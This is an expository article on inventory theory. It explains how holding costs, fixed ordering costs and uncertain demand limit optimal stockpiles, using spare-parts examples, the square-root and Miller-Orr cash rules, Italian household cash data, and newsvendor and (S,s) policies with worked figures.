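# How holding costs limit stockpiles: storage and inventory models, and what they imply for AI systems

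## Stockpiles, the reasons for holding them and the costs of keeping them

A stockpile is a supply that its owner keeps for later use or sale, such as grain in a silo, cash in a wallet or spare parts on a workshop shelf. Economists and operations researchers (people who apply mathematics to running factories, depots and armies) have studied for more than a century how large a stockpile an owner should want. Their models usually give a finite answer, in most cases because keeping things costs money.

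### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount at one moment, such as 600 tonnes of grain in a silo on the first of January. A flow is an amount over a stretch of time, such as 50 tonnes a month going out to the cattle. The two have different units, so they can't be added or compared in size, but dividing the stock by the outflow shows how long the grain will last if no more comes in, which here is twelve months.

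Only flows can change a stock. If a factory owns 20 machines one New Year's Day and 23 the next, it bought three more machines during the year than it scrapped.

The cost of keeping a stock is a flow. A miller pays for a tonne of wheat once, but she pays every month to keep it. A figure such as "two cents a bushel" is of little use to her until she knows whether it is per month, per year or in total.

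### Why anyone holds a stock

One reason to hold a stockpile is that each restocking has a fixed cost, written here as K. A household that eats bread every day doesn't buy flour every day, because each trip to the shop takes the same time and bus fare whether the bag is large or small. Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, one of the founding papers of inventory theory, point out that with any such cost a continuous stream of tiny orders would be infinitely expensive. So orders come in batches, and some stock stays on the shelf between them. Sometimes a timetable forces batching, as in their example of an island depot that can order only when the mail boat calls.

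People also hold reserves against a shortage. When demand jumps or a part breaks, having nothing in stock can be expensive. *An Application of Static Marginal Analysis*, a master's thesis by Devins and Christensen (1976), describes a legal dispute over government parts that reached an aircraft repair contractor late or defective. The original contract was worth about $4.2 million, and the contractor settled for about $2.2 million on top of that. The thesis presents this as an extreme case, and the dispute involved many claims and counterclaims, so the whole settlement should not be attributed to late or defective parts.

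The last reason is that the price may rise. A farmer who expects corn to sell for more in spring than at harvest has a reason to store it, even if she will never use the corn herself and isn't worried about running out.

Economists call these the transactions, precautionary and speculative motives, which John Maynard Keynes used to classify the reasons for holding cash. Mote (1969) applies them to goods in *Operations Research-I*, a teaching note for management students. In *The general theory of employment, interest and money*, Keynes included both sudden expenses and unforeseen chances to buy something cheaply among the precautionary reasons. He also wrote that the need to hold cash depends partly on how cheaply and reliably a person can borrow it at short notice. The same applies to goods, since a workshop whose supplier delivers overnight has less need to stock parts than one that waits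 six weeks for them.

Real stockpiles often serve several of these purposes at once, but the models mostly treat each purpose separately. Arrow and colleagues, for instance, assume the purchase price is known and leave out speculative stocks. Their idea of an inventory is otherwise broad. It includes spare manpower and stand-by equipment, and it applies to hospitals as well as firms.

### What it costs to keep a unit

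Holding cost, or carrying cost, is the total cost of keeping one unit of stock for one period. Its symbol is h, and it has four parts.

*Interest* is what the money tied up in the stock would have earned elsewhere. It is easy to overlook because no one bills for it. Iowa Farm Bureau's *Higher Interest Rates Increase Storage Costs* (2024) gives the example of a farmer who could sell her crop at harvest and pay off her operating loan. If she stores the crop instead, the extra interest on the loan is a cost of storage. A farmer without a loan bears the cost too, because she could have sold the crop and earned interest on the proceeds.

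The *storage charge* is the fee or upkeep per unit, whatever the unit is worth. The owner of a self-storage locker, for example, charges the same rent for a box of old magazines as for a box of silver.

*Decay* is the share of the stock that spoils, wears out or goes out of date. Milk sours, batteries lose their charge, and last year's phone cases lose most of their buyers. Arrow and colleagues list spoilage, leakage and obsolescence among the reasons the cost of carrying a unit depends on its purchase price.

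*Expected loss* is the chance that someone takes the stock, multiplied by what it is worth. If thieves steal one in fifty bicycles from a certain street each year, keeping a $500 bicycle there costs its owner an average of $10 a year, although in most years she loses nothing and occasionally she loses the full $500.

Holding a $40 spare part for a year might cost $4. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the money tied up in the part costs $2, and shelf space costs another $1. If 1 percent of such parts rust beyond use each year and 1.5 percent disappear from the storeroom, the average losses per part are $0.40 and $0.60. The interest and both losses rise with the value of the part, but the cost of shelf space doesn't. This difference affects which costs can limit a stockpile.

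Some storage expenses don't belong in h because they don't grow with time. Iowa Farm Bureau's *Keep a close eye on costs before and after harvest* puts the interest on stored corn at 1 to 2 cents per bushel per month, and on soybeans, which sell for more, at 3 to 5 cents. It also puts the extra handling cost of most farm storage at 2 to 2.5 cents per bushel. The farmer pays for handling only once, however long the grain stays in the bin. Storing corn for six months therefore costs her 6 to 12 cents per bushel in interest plus handling, so waiting pays only if she expects the price to rise by more than roughly 8 to 14.5 cents, or more once she counts drying, spoilage and any rent. The expected rise will be large enough in some years but not in others, which fits the advice of the farm economist Edwards (2015), in *Cost of Storing Grain*, that using storage selectively earns more than using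 it continuously.

The cost of buildings is also easy to misjudge. Arrow and colleagues separate the overhead of a store, which depends on the most it ever has to hold, from the cost of carrying each unit in it. Once a farmer has built a bin, another bushel adds nothing to the cost of storage space until the bin is full, when one more bushel adds the cost of a second bin.

### When to stop adding

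To decide how much to hold, a holder can consider one unit at a time. She adds a unit if its expected benefit over the period covers its holding cost, and stops when the next unit's benefit would not. This rule works when each further unit is worth less than the one before, as is normal for a reserve. The resulting stock is her *chosen limit*, the most she wants to hold, as opposed to the most she could obtain.

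Suppose a workshop has machines that all use the same part. If one breaks and there is no spare, the delay costs $100. The chance of at least one breakdown in the year is 50 percent, of at least two 20 percent, of at least three 5 percent and of at least four 1 percent. The second spare is useful only if there is a second breakdown, and the third only if there is a third, so each additional spare is less likely to be needed. Multiplying each chance by $100 gives an expected saving of $50 from the first spare, $20 from the second, $5 from the third and $1 from the fourth.

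| Spare | Chance of use in the year | Expected saving | Gain at a holding cost of $4 | Gain at a holding cost of $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | $50 | $46 | $49.50 |
| Second | 20% | $20 | $16 | $19.50 |
| Third | 5% | $5 | $1 | $4.50 |
| Fourth | 1% | $1 | −$3 | $0.50 |

At a holding cost of $4 per spare, the workshop keeps three spares, for a total gain of $63 a year. A fourth would save $1 and cost $4, leaving the workshop $3 worse off, even though four spares together save $76 and cost only $16. The average saving per spare is therefore misleading, and the workshop should instead compare the saving from each additional spare with the cost of holding it.

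At a holding cost of $0.50, the fourth spare is worth keeping, but a fifth would be worth keeping only if the chance of using it were at least half a percent. The holding cost has fallen to an eighth of what it was, and the stock has grown by one. How much a stockpile grows when storage gets cheaper depends on how fast the value of each additional unit drops, and in this example it drops very fast.

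If the holding cost is zero, the workshop gains by stocking every spare that has any chance of being used. The rule still compares benefit with cost, but it sets no limit until the chance of use reaches zero, which never happens in many standard models of demand. All four parts of the holding cost must be zero, including interest, so free shelf space alone isn't enough.

The price of the part affects the calculation only through interest, decay and expected loss, all of which grow with the price. The price itself isn't counted because the workshop would have to buy the part after a breakdown anyway, and an unused spare is still on the shelf next year. Arrow and colleagues do charge the full price against each unit in their one-period model, where the marginal cost is that of "buying and carrying an additional unit". They can do so because the model assumes leftover stock is worth nothing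 once the period ends, which fits fresh bread better than machine parts.

The value of each additional spare also falls under a realistic model of demand. Devins and Christensen give the example of a contractor who uses three of an item on average and loses $100 for each one missing. They assume that demand follows the Poisson distribution, the usual description of independent random events, which closely matched the demand for parts on the aircraft engine contract they examined. The first spare then has a 95 percent chance of being used, the fourth 35 percent, the sixth 8 percent and the seventh 3 percent. If holding each spare cost $10, the contractor would stock five. The thirteenth spare has about a two in 100,000 chance of being used and is worth a fifth of a cent, but the contractor would still want it if holding it cost nothing.

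Their parts list for the same engine also shows how cost affects which spares are worth keeping. Two items each had an average demand of 0.02 per engine, so a first spare of either prevented the same number of shortages. One item cost 8 cents and the other $225. If a shortage of either does equal harm, there is a very strong case for keeping a spare of the cheap item and only a weak one for the expensive item.

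In their thesis, though, the limit on the whole stock is a budget, not a holding cost. They add whichever unit prevents the most shortage per dollar, then the next best, until the money runs out. The method came from US Air Force problems. In *A Preferred Method for Designing a Flyaway Kit*, Karr, Geisler and Brown (1955) chose the contents of a kit of limited weight, and in *A Fruitful Application of Static Marginal Analysis*, Karr and Geisler (1956) did the same for a package of fixed total cost. A cap on weight or money forces a choice among items, but the quartermaster would still take more of everything if the cap were higher. With a holding cost, there is a point past which the holder doesn't want another unit even if she could have it.

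A saver's reserve of wealth can also stay finite because the saver is impatient and would rather spend a dollar now than later. This impatience is a preference, and it can limit the reserve even if keeping the money costs nothing, so it is a different cause from holding cost.

### Where the models come from

The oldest of the models is a factory rule from Harris (1913), *How Many Parts to Make at Once*, which balances the cost of carrying parts in stock against the cost of setting up the machines for each new batch. Harris, an engineer with a high-school education, soon gave up management writing for patent law. According to Erlenkotter's (2013) centenary history, *Ford Whitman Harris's Economical Lot Size Model*, the article was then lost for about 75 years. The magazine's publisher had advised readers to tear out articles and file them, which made the article less likely to survive in libraries,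 and later writers copied a faulty reference to a reprint.

Harris argued that interest on capital and set-up costs trade off against each other, so there is one best batch size, and a change in either cost moves it. Holding cost therefore limits a stock only in combination with whatever makes the stock worth having. According to the abstract at the head of his article, however, interest sets a maximum batch size and set-up costs set a minimum, a mistake that is still easy to make. Erlenkotter suspects that an editor wrote the abstract without understanding the problem.

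The next burst of work came after the Second World War. Arrow and colleagues, including Theodore Harris (not Ford Harris), extended the theory to uncertain demand in a 1951 paper. They wrote it at a logistics conference of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. William Baumol in 1952 and James Tobin in 1956 applied the batch reasoning to cash, treating a trip to the bank like a factory set-up. Maurice Allais had published the same model in 1947, as Baumol and Tobin later acknowledged.

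Grain storage has a separate literature. Gustafson (1958), in *Carryover levels for grains*, a US Department of Agriculture technical bulletin, gave a method for calculating how much of one year's crop to keep for the next. Deaton and Laroque (1990), in *On The Behavior of Commodity Prices*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1992, derived what storage by competing traders implies for market prices, given that stocks cannot fall below zero.

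## The square-root rule for restocking goods and cash

A bakery that uses flour at a steady rate has to decide how much to order at a time. Larger orders mean fewer deliveries but more flour in the storeroom. The square-root rule, which Harris worked out for factory batches, gives the order size with the lowest total cost.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose the bakery uses T sacks a year and orders Q sacks at a time. Each delivery has a fixed cost K, and keeping one sack for a year costs h. The bakery places T/Q orders a year, so deliveries cost KT/Q a year. If each delivery arrives just as the last sack runs out, the stock falls steadily from Q to zero and averages Q/2, which costs hQ/2 a year to keep. The price of the flour needs no separate term, because the bakery buys T sacks a year whatever the order size.

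Total yearly cost = KT/Q + hQ/2

As Q grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope with respect to Q, −KT/Q² + h/2, equals zero. Solving for Q gives the rule:

Q = √(2KT/h)

The average stock is half of this. At the best order size the bakery spends equal amounts on deliveries and on storage.

The square root arises because the saving from adding a sack to each order falls with the square of the order size. An extra sack per order saves about KT/Q² a year in delivery costs and adds h/2 in holding costs. If the holding cost rises fourfold, the bakery only has to halve its order size, which quadruples the saving to match. If it uses four times as much flour, the saving quadruples, and doubling the order size brings it back down to h/2. The bakery then holds twice as much stock, which lasts half as long because it uses flour four times as fast.

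If holding stock cost nothing, there would be no limit on how much the bakery should order at once, as with the workshop's spare parts, because a larger order always saves a little more on deliveries. With no delivery cost, the bakery could order each sack as it needed it and would keep no stock.

### Cash as a stock

Baumol (1952), in *The Transactions Demand for Cash*, applied this reasoning to a person who spends money at a steady rate known in advance and gets cash by borrowing or selling investments. Each withdrawal costs a fixed fee, and cash in hand earns no interest.

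Suppose she spends $12,000 a year and each withdrawal costs her $2 in time and bus fares. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a dollar held in cash for a year costs her 5 cents, so h is 0.05. The best withdrawal is √(2 × 2 × 12,000 / 0.05), or about $980.

| Yearly holding cost | Best withdrawal | Average cash | Withdrawals a year | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% interest | $980 | $490 | 12.2 | $49 |
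| 5% interest plus 2% risk of theft | $828 | $414 | 14.5 | $58 |
| 20% interest | $490 | $245 | 24.5 | $98 |

The 2 percent risk of theft raises her holding cost by 40 percent but lowers her average cash by only about 15 percent. Even if the interest rate quadrupled, she would still hold half as much cash as before.

She also loses little by getting the amount wrong. At 5 percent interest, withdrawing $1,960 at a time, twice the best amount, would cost her about $61 a year instead of $49. People with so little at stake may not bother to work out the best amount, which makes the rule harder to test on ordinary households.

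Baumol pointed out that holding cash has economies of scale. A person who spends twice as much needs only about 1.4 times as much cash, whereas under a fixed ratio of cash to spending she would hold twice as much. The square-root rule limits the stock for a given amount of spending, but the stock still grows indefinitely if spending does.

### When converting isn't worth it

The table has the saver making 12.2 withdrawals a year, but the number in any one year must be whole. Tobin (1956), in *The Interest-Elasticity of Transactions Demand For Cash*, allowed only whole numbers of transactions. He also asked whether a person paid in cash should buy bonds at all. He wrote that nearly all economists at the time assumed the cash people needed for everyday payments did not depend on the interest rate.

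In Tobin's model, a person receives an income Y at the start of each period and spends it evenly. She can put some of it into bonds, which pay interest at rate r per period, and sell them when she needs cash. She loses interest if she delays buying the bonds or sells any before her cash runs out. Tobin proved that with n transactions, one purchase and n − 1 sales, she earns the most interest by putting (n − 1)/n of her income into bonds immediately and selling them in equal amounts at equal intervals. Baumol had assumed equal spacing.

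Her gain over simply keeping the cash is:

Net gain = rY(n − 1)/2n − nK

The smallest useful plan has two transactions, because she has to sell the bonds before she can spend the money. It earns rY/4 in interest and costs 2K, so it is worthwhile only if K is less than rY/8.

The person in the earlier example spends $12,000 a year, pays $2 per transaction, and earns 5 percent interest on bonds. If she receives the whole sum each January, she does best by making 12 transactions a year, which leaves her with average cash of $500 and a net gain of $251 a year. If she instead receives $1,000 a month, putting half of it into bonds for half the month earns her about $1.04 each month and costs $4, so she is better off keeping it all in cash.

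Her average cash is $500 in both cases, but only the yearly income gives her a reason to adjust it when interest rates change slightly. With monthly pay, she wouldn't buy any bonds until the rate reached about 19 percent a year. Below that rate, her monthly pay limits how much cash she holds. At an interest rate of 1 percent, Baumol's formula wrongly gives a withdrawal of about $2,190, more than twice her monthly pay. Baumol measured the interest cost against an imaginary plan in which no one ever holds cash and transactions are infinitely frequent, and Tobin traced the oversight to this comparison.

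A fee proportional to the amount converted also makes the economies of scale weaker than the square-root rule alone implies. If the fee is 0.1 percent each way and interest is 5 percent a year, a dollar has to stay in bonds for about 15 days to earn back its fees. The person should keep money she will spend sooner in cash, and this part of her cash grows in direct proportion to her spending.

### Random cash flows and two limits

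A firm often can't predict whether tomorrow's receipts will exceed its payments. Miller and Orr (1966), in *A Model of the Demand for Money by Firms*, replaced the assumption of steady spending with a cash balance that moves at random. The firm sets a lower and an upper limit and does nothing while the balance stays between them. When the balance reaches the lower limit, the firm sells securities to raise it to a return point, and when it reaches the upper limit, the firm buys securities to lower it to the same point.

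The distance between the limits depends on the cost of a transfer K, the daily interest rate i and the variance of daily cash flow σ², a measure of how widely it swings. Breaking Down Finance's *Miller-Orr model*, an online guide, gives it as:

Spread = 3 × (3Kσ²/4i)^(1/3)

The return point lies one-third of the way from the lower limit to the upper limit. If z is the distance from the lower limit to the return point, a balance starting at the return point takes an average of 2z²/σ² days to reach either limit. Doubling z makes the wait four times as long, because random ups and downs largely cancel out. Transfers therefore cost an average of Kσ²/(2z²) a day. The average balance is 4z/3 above the lower limit, which costs 4iz/3 a day in lost interest. The sum of these costs is lowest when z³ = 3Kσ²/(4i), which is why the formula has a cube root.

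Suppose each transfer costs $50, daily cash flow has a standard deviation of $1,000 and interest is 5 percent a year. With a lower limit of zero, the firm lets its balance rise to about $19,500 before returning it to about $6,500, and it holds about $8,700 on average. At 20 percent interest, the average falls by 37 percent to about $5,500, compared with a 50 percent fall under the square-root rule. The firm chooses the upper limit, and pays to transfer cash out when its balance goes above it.

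The assumption of purely random movement is doubtful, since managers can delay a payment or chase a debt. Van der Burg, Song and Tippett say in *A Hyperbolic Model of Optimal Cash Balances* that Miller and Orr acknowledged this. The paper also examines the quarterly balances of 100 randomly chosen large US corporations from 2006 to 2017. About 60 percent did not fit the normal distribution that the paper associates with a random walk. This is stronger evidence against the model's description of cash flows than against the use of limits, which can also suit other kinds of random movement.

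Many holders face both a steady drain and random swings. Frenkel and Jovanovic (1978), in *On Transactions and Precautionary Demand For Money*, modeled both, so the best reserve depends on the average outflow and its variance. They applied the model to countries' international reserves and found the results consistent with it.

### What Italian households do

In the Baumol–Tobin model, people withdraw cash only when they have run out, and the average withdrawal is twice the average balance. Alvarez and Lippi (2007), in *Financial Innovation and the Transactions Demand for Cash*, compared these predictions with a Bank of Italy survey of household finances. They used six rounds from 1993 to 2004, each with 6,000 to 7,200 usable households. They included only households with bank accounts and excluded those headed by a self-employed person, whose cash might belong to a business.

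The table gives the range of yearly averages in their revision of May 2008, ten months before the paper appeared in *Econometrica*.

| Measure | Baumol–Tobin prediction | Households with a cash-machine card | Households without a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal divided by average cash | 2 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Cash left at withdrawal divided by average cash | 0 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.47 |
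| Withdrawals a year, relative to the prediction | 1 | 2.4 to 4.1 | 1.2 to 2.6 |

A preliminary draft of *Financial innovation and the transactions demand for cash* (Alvarez and Lippi, 2006) reported lower withdrawal ratios, summarised as 1.2 to 1.4. The draft left out households with a ratio above 4, which probably explains part of the difference. In the later figures, households without a card come close to the predicted 2 on average, but this is weak support for the model because the median is about 1 in both groups, and both typically withdraw while they still have a good deal of cash.

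Alvarez and Lippi's explanation is that some withdrawals are free. Someone who happens to pass a cash machine may as well use it, even if she still has cash. In their model, these free chances arrive at random, and a trip at any other time costs K. The household tops up its cash to the same level whenever it gets a free chance or runs out. The average amount of cash left when a withdrawal is made, divided by average cash holdings, then equals the share of withdrawals that are free. The survey's figure of about 0.4 therefore implies that about four in ten withdrawals are free.

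They estimate that households with a card get about 22 free chances a year to withdraw cash, and that a special trip costs them about €0.80 at 2004 prices. For households without a card, the estimates are 8 chances and about €1.70. More free chances lead a household to hold less cash on average, because it expects to top up soon.

Between 1993 and 2004, the yearly cost of holding cash in Italy fell from 8.5 to 2.9 percent, mainly because interest rates fell. If nothing else had changed, households following the square-root rule would have held about 70 percent more cash relative to their spending. Households with a card increased their holdings by 40 percent, from 10 days' worth of cash spending to 14, and those without one by 20 percent, from 15 to 18. Alvarez and Lippi attribute the smaller increases to easier withdrawals. They estimate that the number of free chances to withdraw cash roughly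 doubled over the period, while the cost of a special trip roughly halved relative to spending.

After allowing for these changes, they estimate that a 1 percent rise in holding cost reduces cash by 0.43 percent for households with a card and 0.48 percent for those without. Both are close to the 0.5 of the square-root rule. But they calculated these figures from the model, after fitting its costs and free chances to each group, rather than by observing how households respond to interest rates. Simple comparisons of cash with interest rates usually show a much weaker response. The 2006 draft, which controlled for year and province, found a fall of about 0.2 percent, with a margin of error from below zero to about 0.5. The direction matches the theory, but the size remains uncertain.

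Alvarez and Lippi (2008) provide more direct evidence on economies of scale. In the online appendices to *Financial Innovation and the Transactions Demand for Cash*, they compared households of equal size and found that those with 10 percent more cash spending held only about 4 percent more cash. This is close to the 5 percent that the square-root rule predicts, and errors in reported spending could have made the estimate too low.

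The model with free chances fits group averages moderately well but individual households badly. In a statistical test on small groups of similar households, it passed for 57 percent of the groups with a card and 64 percent of those without. In nearly half of the province-and-year averages for households without a card, withdrawals were too rare for any version of the model to explain. Survey answers about cash contain large errors, and households have little money at stake. Alvarez and Lippi estimate that managing cash cost the average household €51 in 1993 and €25 in 2004.

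Large, irregular purchases could explain some of the infrequent withdrawals. The 2008 appendices include a version of the model with sudden expenses and no free chances to withdraw cash. This version explains why people keep cash in reserve, but it predicts fewer withdrawals than most households make. *The demand of liquid assets with uncertain lumpy expenditures* (Alvarez and Lippi, 2013) develops the idea and uses it to interpret cash holdings in Austria and bank deposits of Italian investors.

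### Theft as a cost of holding cash

Alvarez and Lippi include theft in the holding cost. In their model, a thief strikes at random and takes all the cash a household has. A 2 percent yearly chance of this adds as much to the holding cost as a rise of two percentage points in the interest rate. The household also has to make a trip to replace the cash, but the trip costs the same however much the thief took, so it doesn't affect how much cash the household should hold.

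In their *Supplement to "Financial Innovation and the Transactions Demand for Cash"*, Alvarez and Lippi (2009) measured the risk of having cash stolen. For each of four crimes, they multiplied the share of Italians aged 14 or over who were victims in 2002 by the fraction of cases in which the criminal took cash.

| Crime | Share of people affected | Cases in which cash was taken | Yearly chance of losing cash |
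|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-snatching | 0.4% | 49% | 0.20% |
| Pickpocketing | 1.4% | 61% | 0.85% |
| Other theft | 2.2% | 37% | 0.81% |
| Robbery | 0.3% | 59% | 0.18% |
| Total | | | 2.04% |

They then used police statistics to estimate the rate for other years and for each province. The national average stayed between 1.8 and 2.2 percent from 1993 to 2004, with large differences between provinces. The same method gives about 4 percent for the United States in 2005, although the two countries' crime surveys define theft differently.

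In 1993 interest on deposits was 6.1 percent, nearly three times the risk of theft. By 2004 it was 0.7 percent, so theft made up about three-quarters of the cost of holding cash. Without that risk, the best cash balance for households in 2004 would have been about twice as large under the square-root rule. Theft also makes the best balance less sensitive to interest rates. Doubling the 2004 interest rate would have raised the total holding cost by about a quarter and lowered the best balance by about 10 percent, compared with nearly 30 percent without the risk of theft.

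The 2 percent figure may be too high for a household's cash as a whole, since a pickpocket can't take money kept at home. It also assumes that holding more cash doesn't make theft more likely. If it does, an extra dollar also puts the rest of the money at greater risk, and the best balance is lower than the rule gives. A risk that comes with each withdrawal, such as robbery at the cash machine, belongs in K instead, and it is a reason to withdraw more at a time.

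## Stocks against uncertain demand: the newsvendor problem and (S,s) rules

The bakery in the last section knew how much flour it would use. A newsagent who orders tomorrow's papers tonight has to guess how many he will sell. He throws away any he doesn't sell, and has to turn customers away if he runs out.

### One period

Suppose a shop chooses a stock y before it learns the demand. Each unit left over at the end of the period costs h, and each unit of demand the shop can't meet costs b. Its expected cost is:

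L(y) = h × (expected units left over) + b × (expected units short)

Now add one unit to y. If demand turns out higher than y, the extra unit prevents a shortage and saves b. Otherwise it stays on the shelf and costs h. Writing F(y) for the probability that demand is no more than y, the extra unit is worth having as long as b(1 − F(y)) is greater than hF(y). The best stock is therefore the one at which:

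F(y) = b/(b + h)

This is the newsvendor rule. The left side is the probability that the shop meets all demand, so a shop with b = 9 and h = 1 should stock enough to meet all demand nine times out of ten. The best stock level depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

For a real newsagent, h is large because yesterday's paper is worthless. If he loses 60 cents on each unsold copy and 40 cents of profit on each missed sale, he should stock enough to meet all demand on only 40 percent of days. If demand averages 100 copies with a standard deviation of 20, he should order about 95, slightly less than average demand.

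In the table, b stays at 9 while the holding cost falls. One column is for normally distributed demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the other is for demand that is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150.

| Holding cost h | Probability of meeting all demand | Best stock, normal demand | Best stock, demand between 50 and 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 75% | 113.5 | 125 |
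| 1 | 90% | 125.6 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 145.8 | 148.9 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 161.2 | 149.9 |
| 0 | 100% | no limit | 150 |

As with the workshop's spare parts, free storage leaves no limit unless demand has a maximum, which the normal distribution doesn't.

Even so, under normal demand the best stock grows very slowly as the holding cost falls. Cutting h from 1 to 0.1 adds 20 units, and cutting it tenfold again adds only 15. The best stock would reach 200 units only if h fell to about one 3.5-millionth of the shortage cost. The growth is slow because extreme demand is very rare under a normal distribution. If the chance of demand above y were instead proportional to 1/y², as it roughly is for some kinds of disaster, cutting an already small h a hundredfold would make the best stock about ten times as large.

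### Many periods and a fixed cost

A grocer can sell today's leftover tins tomorrow. Suppose she checks her shelves once a period, and customers who find them empty wait for the next delivery. If orders had no fixed cost, she would refill to the newsvendor level each time. With a fixed cost K per order, it's wasteful to place an order just to replace two tins. She could instead let the stock run down to some level s and then refill it to a higher level S. This seems sensible, though it's not obvious that such a simple rule is the best one.

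The proof works backward from the last period. Let C_n(x) be the lowest expected cost with n periods left and x units in stock, where a negative x means that customers are waiting. The grocer picks a stock y of at least x, pays v for each unit she buys, and then faces a random demand D:

C_n(x) = min over y ≥ x of { [K if y > x] + v(y − x) + L(y) + E[C_{n−1}(y − D)] }

After the last period there are no more costs, so C_0 is zero. It helps to collect everything that depends on y, apart from K, into one function:

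G_n(y) = vy + L(y) + E[C_{n−1}(y − D)]

Ordering at stock x is worthwhile if raising the stock to some higher level y reduces G_n by more than K. But G_n may have several dips, because a stock that lasts two whole periods, for example, is often better than one that runs out halfway through the second. If the dips are badly placed, the grocer might do best to order at a stock of 5 or 15 but not at 10.

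Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that this can't happen. Rossi, Chen and Tarim (2023), in *On the stochastic inventory problem under order capacity constraints*, restate the property he used, K-convexity. A function g is K-convex if, for every x and all positive distances u and w:

K + g(x + u) ≥ g(x) + u × [g(x) − g(x − w)]/w

If you draw a straight line through any two points on an ordinary bowl-shaped curve and extend it to the right, the curve never drops below the extended line. A K-convex curve may drop below it, but never by more than K.

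Let S be the stock at which G_n is lowest, and let s be the level below S at which G_n is exactly K higher than at S. Suppose G_n were lower at some stock x below s than at s. The line through the curve's points at x and s would then slope upward and, at S, lie more than K above the curve, which K-convexity forbids. So at every stock below s, refilling to S costs no more than not ordering.

The same argument shows that the grocer orders nothing at any stock above s. If G_n rose more than K above its lowest value somewhere between s and S, the line from s through that point would also slope upward and pass more than the allowed K above the curve at S. If it paid to order from some x above S up to y, the line from S through x couldn't slope downward, because S is the lowest point, so it would pass more than K above the curve at y.

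Scarf then showed that if G_n is K-convex, so is C_n, and that averaging over demand and adding the convex cost L(y) preserve K-convexity. By working backward from the last period, it follows that an (S,s) rule is best in every period, though S and s may change as the end approaches. With no end date and unchanging conditions, the same S and s apply in every period. Feinberg and Liang (2016), in *On the Optimality Equation for Average Cost Markov Decision Processes*, prove that when the goal is the lowest average cost, ordering and waiting are equally good at s.

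The full proof took decades to complete. According to Feinberg's tutorial (2016), *Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control*, Zabel found and fixed gaps in Scarf's argument. Iglehart, and Veinott and Wagner, extended the result to an unlimited number of periods, and Beyer and Sethi later fixed gaps in those proofs.

### What keeps S finite

The argument assumes that G_n has a lowest point, which requires very large stocks to be expensive. Feinberg and Liang (2016), in *Structure of Optimal Policies to Periodic-Review Inventory Models with Convex Costs*, state the usual assumption that the holding cost is convex and grows without limit as the stock grows. With a constant h, adding a unit to an enormous stock when n periods remain costs nh on top of the purchase price, because the unit will stay in stock until the end.

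The purchase price can also limit the stock. If the grocer discounts future costs, buying a tin today instead of next year costs her a year's interest on its price. In Feinberg and Liang's equations, the price term alone makes G_n grow without limit, even if storage is free. The price drops out when the goal is the lowest average cost per period over an unlimited future, as it does in the square-root rule. *Finding Optimal (s, S) Policies Is About as Simple as Evaluating a Single Policy* (Zheng and Federgruen, 1991) uses this goal, so only h can limit the stock in its examples, and h must then include interest.

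For long-run average cost, an (S,s) rule can be optimal even if the holding cost doesn't grow forever. Federgruen and Zipkin (1984), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing Optimal (s, S) Policies*, use a weaker condition, under which Veinott had proved such a rule optimal in 1966. The expected one-period cost, L(y), must have a single valley and eventually rise more than K above its minimum on both sides. The holding cost can therefore level off, provided it does so at a high enough value.

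### Computing the two levels

Managers rarely computed exact (S,s) rules before the 1980s because they believed it took too much computing. Federgruen and Zipkin called this belief a "myth" and solved 768 test problems in an average of 0.39 seconds each on a mainframe of the time. Zheng and Federgruen's later method is simpler and takes at most 2.4 times as many steps as calculating the cost of a single rule, not counting the steps needed to compute the values of L(y).

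The long-run average cost of a rule is K plus the expected holding and shortage costs between two orders, divided by the expected number of periods between them. In Zheng and Federgruen's version, the shop orders when its stock is at or below s. The search goes as follows:

1. Set S at the newsvendor level, then lower s one unit at a time until L(s) is at least as high as the average cost of the rule.
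2. Raise S by one unit. If this lowers the average cost, keep the new S, and raise s for as long as L(s + 1) is at least as high as the new average cost.
3. Repeat the second step until L(S) is higher than the lowest average cost found so far.

In one of their examples, demand is Poisson with a mean of 10 units a period, and K = 64, h = 1 and b = 9. The newsvendor level is 14. Every increase in S from 15 to 40 lowers the cost, and no further increase does. The search ends with s = 6, S = 40 and an average cost of 35.022 a period.

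Readers can check these numbers by hand. Starting from 40, the stock takes about 3.9 periods on average to fall to 6 or below. In that time the shop expects to pay about 72.5 in holding and shortage costs, plus 64 for the order. The total is 136.5, which over 3.9 periods averages 35.0 per period. At a stock of 7, waiting one more period costs an expected 29.4, which is below that average, so the shop waits. At a stock of 6, waiting would cost an expected 37.1, which is above the average, so the shop orders.

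The average cost also puts an upper limit on S. At a stock of 46, the shop would expect to have 36 units left after the period, which would cost 36, more than the average of 35.022. Zheng and Federgruen prove that the best S is never at a level where the expected cost for one period exceeds the average, so here it must be 45 or less. The older bound that Federgruen and Zipkin used allows anything up to 79.

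If the holding cost levels off too early, the limit on stock disappears. Suppose storage never cost the shop in this example more than 30 a period, however much it held. Its average cost would fall toward 30 as its orders grew, because it would rarely pay the fixed cost of ordering. Letting the stock run down between orders would save only about 46 in storage, less than the 64 the shop pays for the next order, so every finite S would cost more than 30 a period and some larger S would always be cheaper.

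A delay in delivery changes L(y) but not the method. If orders take three periods to arrive, the shop has to cover four periods of demand with its stock and outstanding orders. In the newsvendor example with h = 1, average demand over that time quadruples to 400, but the standard deviation only doubles to 40, because independent ups and downs partly cancel. The reserve above average demand therefore also doubles, from 25.6 units to 51.3.

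### Comparison with the square-root batch

The square-root rule for the same K, h and average demand gives a batch of √(2 × 64 × 10), or 35.8 units. In the Poisson example, the gap between S and s is 34 units, but the average order is about 39 because the stock has usually fallen below 6 by the time the shop checks it.

The agreement is weaker at higher demand. The table gives more examples from Zheng and Federgruen with the same costs, along with the square-root batch for comparison.

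| Mean demand per period | s | S | S − s | Square-root batch | Average cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 40 | 34 | 35.8 | 35.0 |
| 20 | 14 | 62 | 48 | 50.6 | 49.2 |
| 40 | 33 | 87 | 54 | 71.6 | 64.5 |
| 61 | 52 | 131 | 79 | 88.4 | 77.9 |
| 63 | 54 | 73 | 19 | 89.8 | 78.3 |

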